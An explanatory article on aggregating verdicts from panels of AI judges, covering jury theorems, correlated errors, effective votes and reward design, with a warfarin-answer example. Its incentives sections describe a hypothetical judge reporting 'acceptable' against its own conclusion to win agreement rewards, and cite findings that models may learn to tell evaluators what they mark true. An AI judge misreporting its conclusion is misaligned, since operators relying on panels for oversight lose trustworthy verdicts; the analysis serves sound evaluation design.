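# Combining the verdicts of several AI judges

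## The task of combining AI verdicts

An AI judge is an AI model used to assess an output, usually another model's. Most AI judges are large language models (LLMs), and using them this way is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives the item to assess and a prompt with the criteria, and it returns a verdict, which can be a yes or no, a score, or a ranking. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists three uses for judges: grading other models' answers, checking data such as labels, and monitoring what autonomous agents do. A panel is several judges whose verdicts on the same item are combined into one. An aggregation rule is the procedure for combining them, such as taking a majority vote or averaging the scores.

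A judge can assess one answer alone, pick the better of two, or compare an answer with a reference answer supplied by a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes all three formats and notes that the reference helps most on factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

### Why people use judges, and why several

The main reason for using AI judges is volume. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on 300 patient records with four scores for each, requiring more than 10,000 assessments, far more than a panel of medical experts could make. Three models scored the outputs independently, with the source of each output hidden, and the mean of their scores was the panel's verdict. AI judges are also cheap, and they agree with people fairly well on easy material. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites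 earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time.

A single AI judge can be inconsistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges. Judges can also disagree widely with each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models the same clinical responses and the same scoring guide. On one set of diagnostic cases, the mean score was 57% from Claude Opus 4.6, 59% from GPT-5 and 74% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's mean matched the one physicians gave on those cases, but on a set of published hospital cases Gemini gave a mean of 77% and physicians gave 88%. Claude was the harshest of the three models on the hospital cases and the most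 lenient on emergency-room cases, so a fixed correction for each judge would not remove these differences.

Another worry is that models prefer their own writing. This concern was a large part of the original case for panels, but Buckley and colleagues tested their three judges for this bias on four clinical tasks and found no systematic effect.

Pooling several judges sometimes helps a lot and sometimes hurts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used ten judges to check whether clinical summaries contained certain facts, and the panel agreed with a majority of seven physicians much more closely than any single judge did. But when Buckley and colleagues combined their three judges, the combination agreed with physicians on 44% of the diagnostic responses, while Gemini alone agreed on 68%.

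### Five judges and one medical answer

Suppose a person who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot which over-the-counter painkiller is safe. The chatbot recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding, but doesn't mention that taking paracetamol regularly for more than a few days can also strengthen warfarin's effect. Of five judges, A, B and C rate the answer acceptable and D and E rate it unacceptable, so the panel accepts it by majority. Suppose careful physicians would have rejected it because of the omission. The panel has then failed, and the 3–2 count is not enough to determine why.

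One possibility is that A, B and C missed the omission and reported what they concluded, which was wrong. This is a statistical problem of estimating how often judges err and whether they err on the same items.

The other possibility is that C caught the omission, concluded that the answer was unacceptable, and reported "acceptable" anyway. This is a problem of incentives. It needs no malice, only a badly chosen reward. Say the operator gives each judge a point whenever its report matches that of another judge picked at random. C is 90% sure that the answer is unacceptable. It also expects any other judge to flag such an omission only 40% of the time, and to flag a sound answer by mistake 5% of the time. The chance that the other judge reports "unacceptable" is then

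0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365.

C earns a point 36.5% of the time by reporting its conclusion and 63.5% of the time by reporting the opposite. If D and E share C's expectations, they will also switch, and the panel will accept the answer unanimously even though three of its five members concluded the opposite. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) states more generally that rewarding agreement encourages judges to suppress a conclusion they expect to be in the minority. Such rewards typically work only if each judge expects others to report the same conclusion it reached more often than any alternative, whatever that conclusion is.

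The two failures call for different repairs. If A, B and C are mistaken, rewarding honesty changes nothing, because their reports are already honest. The operator needs a judge that knows the drug interaction, a reference answer in the prompt, or a rule that gives more weight to judges who are good at this kind of question. If C is misreporting, the panel already has enough knowledge to get the answer right, since three of the five judges reached the correct conclusion. New judges under the same reward would have the same incentive to misreport. Weighting judges by their record does not reliably help either, because the reward has distorted the reports that make up the record. In this case, the operator has to change the reward or the voting rule.

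The separation is not perfect. A reward can also reduce error, if it leads a judge to put more effort into the item.

Even when every judge wants only a correct panel verdict, a judge may have reason to misreport its own view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues lean towards innocence, so innocence is more likely than she had thought, and she votes to acquit. If everyone reasons this way, the jury acquits a defendant whom every member believes guilty. This reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely, so it fails if everyone follows it, but sincere voting by everyone is generally not stable either. Human jurors may not reason like this in practice, and neither may a model that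 simply answers its prompt.

### Terms from statistics

Judges are conditionally independent if, once the true answer is fixed, one judge's verdict gives no information about another's. The true answer has to be fixed because two good judges will often agree simply because both are usually right, and that agreement is harmless. The test is whether, among unacceptable answers, judge B is more likely to accept an answer when judge A has accepted it.

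Keeping the judges apart does not guarantee independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, human voters who never influence each other still err together when they share evidence, concepts or circumstances. Language models acting as judges share overlapping training data, the same prompt and the same answer to assess, which may be fluent but incomplete. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got a similar figure for a panel of 32 on one of their measures.

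*SycoEval-EM* (2026) contains a clinical example of such a blind spot. Three AI judges labelled simulated emergency consultations by majority vote, and two clinicians labelled 95 of the same conversations. The panel and the clinicians agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had acquiesced to the patient. But one clinician put 5.3% of the conversations in a category called avoidance, the other put 10.5% there, and the panel put none, a discrepancy that could not have been found from the panel's votes alone.

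Researchers can check a panel of AI judges against gold items, for which a trusted source has already supplied the correct verdict. In medicine that source is usually a group of physicians, whose time is scarce. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, had 20 clinicians rate answers from a subset of just two of its benchmarks to check its panel. Physicians also disagree with one another. In the study by Buckley and colleagues, they agreed on 95% of responses in one task and 67% in another, so a judge that matches a single physician 70% of the time may be poor or may be about as good as a second physician, depending on the task.

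### Terms from economics

A signal is a judge's private conclusion about an item, which the judge may or may not report. In the second story, C's signal was "unacceptable" but its verdict was "acceptable". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes honesty, which is reporting one's beliefs accurately, from truthfulness, which is being right. Economists mostly use "truthful" to mean honest in this sense, so a "truthful report" in their theorems is one that matches the signal, even if the signal is wrong. Nobody can read a language model's signal directly, and people disagree about how far models have beliefs at all. The theorems assume that a signal exists, but whether a given model has one stable enough for them to apply is an empirical question.

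The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) reports that the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In a panel of AI judges, the messages are the verdicts, and the outcome is the combined verdict plus whatever the operator does to the judges as a result. The mechanism therefore consists of the aggregation rule and the judges' rewards.

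In an equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing its message, given what the others send. A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition, since it is best for a participant whatever the others do. Suppose the operator gives judge C a point for matching the physicians' verdict on a gold item, and C acts only to maximize its points. Reporting the verdict it rates as more likely is then a dominant strategy, because the other four judges don't affect its score. If the operator instead gives C a point for matching judge D, C's best report depends on what D does. Honest reporting by both may be an equilibrium, but so is both reporting "acceptable" every time without reading the answer, which earns points more reliably.

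### What counts as a reward for a model

In practice, an AI judge's reward is a training signal, its weight in the panel, or its place on the panel, because money doesn't work as a reward for a language model.

When a reward is used as a training signal, the operator scores the model's reports and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring reports become more likely. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored models' answers by peer prediction, which rewards a report according to how it relates to other models' reports and needs no answer key. For each question, they trained a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. They also used the scores to rank models, which required no training.

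Training has a limit that payment in the usual economic models does not. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The model may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would mark as true. Such a model gives the same answers as an honest one on gold items, where the evaluators are right. Their answers differ on items where the evaluators would be wrong, which are often the ones a panel is there to judge.

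A panel of judges can be adjusted by changing which judges it includes and how much weight each one gets. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that does both. For each item, it predicts how reliable every available judge will be, keeps the few with the highest predictions, and weights each by its share of their combined predicted reliability. If it kept three judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights would be 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

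A weight acts as a reward only if something responds to it. Qiu and colleagues name two ways a score can shape a model's reports. The model can be trained on the score, or it can reason, while answering, about how to raise it. A developer could also tune a model to keep its place on the panel. If none of these applies, the weight is only a statistical correction. The judge may still misreport because of habits left by earlier training, and prompts can also affect its verdicts. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, found that judges were more lenient towards identical answers when told what would follow from their verdicts.

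### Where the ideas come from

The statistical side goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in his jury theorem of 1785 that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. The theorem was largely forgotten after his death until Duncan Black rediscovered his work in the twentieth century. The incentive side comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that Hurwicz began in 1960 and that Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed. It starts from the observation that people often gain by misrepresenting information that only they have. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' example, the owner of a piano and a possible buyer each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The owner overstates and the buyer understates, so some trades that would have benefited both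 never happen. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large model as judge with a panel of three smaller language models from different developers and pooling their scores. They reported closer agreement with people at less than a seventh of the cost.

### The order of the work

For someone who has to build the panel of five, or decide whether to trust one, the decisions come in roughly this order:

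1. Decide whether a panel is worth having, or whether the best of the five judges would do better alone.
2. Choose the judges, looking at which items each gets wrong as well as how many.
3. Decide whether the judges may read one another's reasoning before they report.
4. Choose the aggregation rule. A yes-or-no verdict on the warfarin answer needs a different rule from a score out of ten, a ranking of several answers, or separate verdicts on accuracy and safety that must fit together.
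5. Give the judges reason to report what they concluded, through a voting rule that leaves nothing to gain from misreporting, through rewards that compare the judges with one another, or through rewards on gold items.
6. Check the result: which verdicts to accept, which to send to a physician, and how to notice when the panel has gone wrong.

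## When a majority is more accurate than its best member

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a panel's majority verdict is more accurate than any single judge if the judges are equally accurate, better than chance, and err independently. AI judges usually differ in accuracy and share some errors. Unequal accuracy can make the majority worse than the best judge alone, and shared errors can limit the majority's accuracy no matter how many judges are added.

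### The theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists the other assumptions: every judge is right with the same probability p, the verdicts are independent, a simple majority decides, and each answer is equally likely to be correct before the vote. As the panel grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

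For an odd number n of judges, the smallest majority is m = (n + 1)/2, and the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over h = m, …, n.

Here h is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick those h judges out of n. For five judges with an accuracy of 70%, the three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right:

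10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The panel is right about 84% of the time, 14 percentage points more than any of its members. Accuracy rises quickly as judges are added. With thirteen judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. As the panel grows, the share of correct verdicts gets close to p, the probability that each judge is right, so when p is above one half, most of the verdicts are correct.

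A single accuracy figure can hide a failure of the main condition. If 90% of the answers in a batch are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but rejects none of the unacceptable ones. A later version of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, therefore requires each judge to be right more than half the time whichever answer is correct. If five independent judges each reject 40% of unacceptable answers, their majority will reject only 32% of them.

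### Average member, random member, best member

Independence does not make a panel better than its best judge. Take three independent judges who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right with probability

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792.

The judges' average accuracy is 70%, so the panel is nine points more accurate than the average member. A judge picked at random has a two in three chance of being a 60% judge, so the panel is usually more accurate than a random member too. But it is eleven points less accurate than the best member.

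People often use the term "wisdom of crowds" for these comparisons without distinguishing between them. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, finds ample evidence that groups beat their average member but only some evidence that they beat their best members. He also cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which the group was often only modestly better than a randomly selected forecaster.

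When judges give scores, beating the average member is a very low standard for a panel, because the squared error of the mean score can never exceed the judges' average squared error, however bad the judges are. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 10 and three judges give it 5, 5 and 10. The mean is 6.7, with a squared error of about 7, while the judges' squared errors average about 13. The panel did better than its average member, but two of the three judges were closer to the correct score than the panel was.

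If an operator deciding whether to pay for a panel can tell which judge is best, that judge is the right comparison. Without gold items, the operator's choice of best judge may be little better than a guess, so a panel that is more accurate than a random member still has some value.

When three judges are independent, the majority overrules the best judge only when the other two both disagree with it. The majority is therefore more accurate than the best judge only if the other two are right more often than not in those cases. This happens when the product of their odds of being right is larger than the best judge's odds. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 60% to odds of 1.5 to 1. Two 60% judges have a product of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, far short of 9, so they can't improve on a 90% judge. They can improve only on a judge below about 69%. To improve on a 90% judge, two equally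 accurate judges would each need to be above 75%.

Adding two weaker judges can produce a majority that is more accurate than the best judge alone, as Feld and Grofman point out in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*. If one judge is right 70% of the time and the other two 65%, their majority is right 74% of the time. A modest change in one judge's accuracy can determine whether a majority vote helps. In an example from Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), the judges are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best one should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best possible rule, at about 72%.

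Adding judges can also make a good panel worse. A majority vote of three independent judges with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60% is right 92% of the time. Adding two more 60% judges lowers this to 88%, which is worse than either strong judge alone. Giving the strong judges more weight would prevent this drop.

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that, even when independent judges differ in accuracy, the majority approaches certainty as the panel grows, provided average accuracy stays above one half. Small panels have no such guarantee. In one of their examples, three judges have accuracies of 100%, 28% and 28%, which average 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time.

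Experiments with AI judges show that a panel's best member is hard to beat. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether answers were correct, and formed all ten possible three-judge panels from its five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge, and the worst reached 88.82%. Kohli found that the best of nine judges outperformed the whole panel, and attributes this to the weaker judges' redundant votes diluting the best judge's verdict. Verga and colleagues' result in favour of panels is compatible with this, because the single large judge in their comparison was not a member of the panel.

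A panel can be more accurate than its best member when the operator has enough known outcomes to learn how to combine the judges. Douven asked 15 language models for probabilities on prediction-market questions. He trained two combination rules on 160 questions and tested them on 94 others that were settled after every model's training data ended. Both rules were more accurate than every individual model. Neither rule was a majority vote, and building them required known outcomes.

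### One misleading item in ten

So far the judges have erred independently. Now suppose that some items tend to mislead all of them. On nine items in ten, each judge is right 80% of the time. The tenth, like the warfarin answer, has an omission that few judges notice, so each judge is right only 20% of the time. The judges never communicate, and their errors are independent within each kind of item.

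By the formula, five judges are right on 94.2% of the ordinary items and 5.8% of the misleading ones. Overall that gives

0.9 × 0.942 + 0.1 × 0.058 = 0.854.

Each judge's average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. An operator who knew only this figure and assumed independence would predict 89% for the panel of five, and the prediction gets worse as the panel grows:

| Judges | Majority accuracy with misleading items | Prediction from 74% and independence |
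|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 82% | 83% |
| 5 | 85% | 89% |
| 11 | 89% | 96% |
| No limit | 90% | 100% |

Adding judges raises accuracy on the ordinary items but lowers it on the misleading ones, from 20% with one judge to 6% with five and 1% with eleven. As the panel grows, it approaches getting every ordinary item right and every misleading item wrong, so its overall accuracy can never pass 90%. A single judge that was right 92% of the time would be more accurate than a panel of these judges of any size.

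The panel of five still beats its best member here, since all five are equally accurate at 74%. What the shared errors destroy is the promise that more judges will eventually fix the rest. It doesn't take much: the correlation between two judges' errors in this example is only 0.17. (Correlations measured in real panels belong to the choice of judges.)

The example also shows why conditional independence is hard to achieve. If only the true answer is fixed, the judges are not independent, because one judge's error makes it more likely that the item is misleading and that the others are wrong too. Fixing the kind of item as well makes the judges independent, but then they are no longer competent on every kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises. Independence is plausible only after fixing every influence the judges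 share, and some of those influences will push most judges towards the wrong answer.

### Theorems for correlated votes

A 2013 theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann covers misleading items in general. Judges don't have to be competent on every kind of item, as long as their accuracy is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by that margin. In the example, 80% accuracy is nine times as common as 20%, so the condition holds. The majority then becomes more accurate as the panel grows through odd sizes. Its accuracy approaches the share of items on which judges are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

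Pivato (2017) reviews the earlier work in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a large group is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters, which measures how much their votes move together, is small enough. Pivato extends this to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance becomes small as the group grows. In the misleading-item example, the average covariance stays the same as judges are added, so the panel's accuracy stalls at 90%. Ladha's 1993 theorem covers voters who are interchangeable but not independent. Their votes behave as if they all shared one accuracy that varies from question to question, as in the example. Dietrich and List showed in 2004 that voters who all rely on a few unreliable sources can't become more reliable than those sources, however many vote.

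Philip Boland (1989) studied another kind of dependence, in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time, and each of the others copies the leader with probability 0.2. When the leader is wrong, another voter is right only by voting independently and getting the answer right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Because this is below one half, the majority of a large group is wrong whenever the leader is, and the group is only as accurate as the leader. If everyone is right 70% of the time, the same thing happens once the copying probability passes about 0.29. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to groups that have both an opinion leader and members of unequal accuracy. Copying becomes a concern for AI judges when they can read one another's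 verdicts.

How much correlation lowers a majority's accuracy depends on its form. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that in one standard model, where voters share an accuracy that varies smoothly from item to item, the accuracy of a three-voter majority falls steadily as correlation rises, from Condorcet's value for independent voters to that of a single voter. In the paper's data on stock-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, the majority was right 59.9% of the time, roughly as often as one model alone, compared with the 64.9% expected if the models were independent. Kaniovski (2008) finds that when voters are equally accurate and positively correlated, enlarging a jury can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it beyond that.

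Positive correlation does not always lower the majority's accuracy, though. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with three voters, each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 50% of cases, exactly two are right in 30%, and none are right in 20%. Their errors are strongly correlated, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78% it would reach if the voters were independent. This happens because the majority is wrong only when all three voters are wrong, so a correct vote is never outvoted.

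A majority can do much better when its members tend to make their errors on different questions. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters of whom one, nobody knows which, is certain to be wrong on any given question, while the other two are each right with probability r. If r is 0.9, each voter is right 60% of the time overall and the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% if the voters' errors were independent. Because one voter is always wrong, any unanimous verdict from this group is wrong too.

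### The theorem applied to AI panels

Sasahara and colleagues apply the theorem to panels of AI judges and to repeated answers from one model. They ask how often a panel will be divided, with at least two members on each side, even if every assumption holds. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time split three to two on 44% of items, although their majority is right on 84%. With twenty judges at 90%, the majority is almost never wrong, yet the panel is divided on 61% of items. A divided vote therefore doesn't prove that the panel is failing, though the margin does affect how much to trust a particular verdict.

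They also find that a correct majority is always more likely than a split when each judge's accuracy, p, is at least 0.8. Below that, a split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough, starting at 14 judges when p is 0.7 and at 6 when p is 0.6. As a large panel grows, each added judge multiplies the chance of a near-unanimous vote by roughly p and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)). The threshold is 0.8 because these two factors are equal there.

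A simple way to make a panel is to run the same judge many times. With the prompt and settings fixed, the runs on a given item are independent, but p, the probability of a correct verdict, is now specific to that item. Where p is below one half, extra runs make the majority more likely to be wrong, because repetition averages out the judge's random variation without correcting its misconceptions.

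Even without misleading items, the judges' average accuracy is a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 independent judges with 51% accuracy on half the items in a batch and 89% on the other half. Their average accuracy is 70%, but the majority is right only 76% of the time, compared with 94% if the judges had 70% accuracy on every item. The majority does worse because the judges are close to guessing on the hard half, where combining their verdicts helps little.

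### Conditions to check

Most of these checks need gold items that resemble the items the panel will judge.

1. The question has two answers, one of them correct, and the panel takes a vote. Averaged scores need a different analysis. With more than two options, the theorem's large-panel result still holds for independent, equally accurate judges if each is likelier to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.
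2. Each judge is right more than half the time on acceptable answers and, separately, on unacceptable ones.
3. No judge is far ahead of the rest. For three judges, multiply the odds of the weaker two and compare the product with the odds of the best. Because this assumes independence, passing is encouraging but not conclusive.
4. The judges are rarely all wrong together. Five independent judges at 74% would all be wrong on about 0.1% of items, but in the misleading-item example this happens on 3.3%. On 300 gold items that is the difference between probably none and about ten.
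5. The judges did not see one another's verdicts. If they did, look at the items where the most influential judge was wrong and check that each of the others was still right more than half the time.
6. The majority beats the best judge on gold items that played no part in identifying that judge, since a judge picked for its high score probably owes some of that score to luck. Only the items on which the two disagree matter, and the panel is worth having if the majority is right on clearly more than half of them.

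## Choosing judges whose errors do not overlap

When judges tend to be wrong on the same items, adding more of them soon stops helping. An operator choosing a panel therefore needs to know how often each candidate errs and how much its errors overlap with the others'. Whether two judges come from the same developer is a poor guide to this overlap, so the operator has to measure it.

### Measuring the overlap

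The measurement takes four steps:

1. Run every candidate judge separately on the same gold items.
2. For each judge, record a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right.
3. For each pair of judges, compute the correlation between their two columns of ones and zeros.
4. Average the correlations over all pairs to get r, and compute the effective number of votes for k judges:

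k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The correlation in step 3 is

(b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two judges' error rates and b is the share of items that both get wrong. Suppose judges A and B each get 60 of 200 gold items wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 18 items. If they are both wrong on 34, the correlation is (0.17 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.38.

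The formula in step 4 comes from survey statistics. If one verdict has variance v, the average of k independent verdicts has variance v/k. If every pair of verdicts has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. It equals k when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. For any r above 0, it cannot exceed 1/r, however many judges the operator adds.

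Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. They are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes, and an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth 2.56. The table shows how much depends on the correlation:

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

The estimate does not need a huge set of gold items. Kohli's settled at around 200 to 300.

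The effective number of votes measures only how much the judges' errors overlap. Nine judges that toss coins count as nine votes because their errors are uncorrelated. A lower number also doesn't always mean a less accurate majority. In the example from Sasahara and colleagues in which a correct vote is never outvoted, the three voters' errors have a correlation of 0.52, so they are worth about 1.5 votes, yet their majority is slightly more accurate than that of three independent voters. An operator should therefore also check the majority's accuracy on gold items.

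How many votes a panel of judges is worth also depends on what counts as an error. The 32 judges that Li and colleagues tested were worth about two votes when each verdict was scored as right or wrong. The same verdicts were then compared with the full spread of human opinion on each item. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset, when measured by how closely its split matched the human split, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion were. The last range is the highest but the least useful for someone who wants correct verdicts, because judges can deviate in many directions and still be far off on average.

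### The case for mixing model families

Verga and colleagues drew their judges from different model families, hoping that pooling the verdicts would reduce each model's bias towards its own writing. The panel was Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. They compared it with GPT-4, a larger judge outside the panel, on three sets of factual questions with reference answers. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

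| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

This study's headline comparison was with GPT-4, not with the average judge, as Kohli describes it. The panel beat all three of its members on two datasets, though it beat the best member by only 0.014 and 0.004, and it lost to Haiku on the third. GPT-4 was also easier to beat than its reputation suggests. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's. So the study is decent evidence that three cheap judges can replace an expensive one, but it doesn't show that judges from different families make different mistakes.

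### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested that assumption with a panel of nine models, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those with low, medium and high human disagreement.

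Kohli ran a simulation to estimate how much it would have helped if the judges had been independent. For each judge, Kohli counted how often it gave each answer when each label was correct, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. The simulation then drew nine independent verdicts per item from these frequencies and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times for every item.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
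|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy if independent (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel fell short of the simulation by 22, 14 and 8 percentage points. It barely beat its best member on MNLI and did clearly worse than its best member on the other two datasets. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 for independent judges.

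Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or raising the randomness of the outputs hardly helped, leaving the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth slightly, to 1.94 votes, and accuracy on MNLI dropped to 69.2%.

### Ambiguous items and a best judge picked afterwards

One reason to question this design is that many of the items have no clearly correct answer. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a label that at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on 22 of them no label had the support of half the annotators. On such an item, a "wrong" verdict may just be a less popular reading of an ambiguous sentence.

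Ambiguity alone makes errors overlap. Kohli roughly estimated how much by forming imaginary panels of ten people, drawing labels at random from the 100 available for each item. These panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, even though every draw was independent. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models, so ambiguity seems to explain some of the overlap but not most of it. Two other results support this. The nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 clear items and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with fixed correct answers where judges pick the better of two responses.

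The 22-point gap is harder to interpret. The simulation treats all items with the same label and a similar level of disagreement as equally hard, so anything else that makes an item misleading counts against the judges. No choice of judges could recover the whole gap. The effective number of votes and the comparison with the best judge are more useful for choosing a panel.

The other problem is that Kohli identified the best judge from the same items used to score it, so luck probably raised its score. With 1,000 items, a judge's measured accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so luck could explain part of the 2.5-point lead on AlphaNLI but not the 6.5-point lead on SNLI. The best judge also differed between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI but third on MNLI, where Qwen3-32B led. Kohli acknowledges that finding the best judge requires gold labels, but measuring error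 correlations requires them too, so an operator who can measure the correlations can also find the best judge.

In a study from Amazon, the majority vote of a panel with just as much overlap was still at least as accurate as any single judge on it. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes.

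The scoring favoured the panel, though. Every item came with a label from the process that had generated it, and on 89% of items Scarinci and colleagues accepted this label because the panel's majority agreed with it. Any judge that dissented on those items was automatically marked wrong. An expert rechecked 400 of these labels and overturned 3%, but none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. I think this suggests that unanimity deserves more trust when the answer can be looked up in a text than when people disagree about it.

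### More capable models make more similar mistakes

As models improve, their mistakes are becoming more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with a third if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

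When two models both missed a question, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they chose the same wrong option by about 2 points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where agreement rose by about 5 points when either model was one standard deviation more accurate. Some of the pairs that agreed most had no obvious connection. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

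Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

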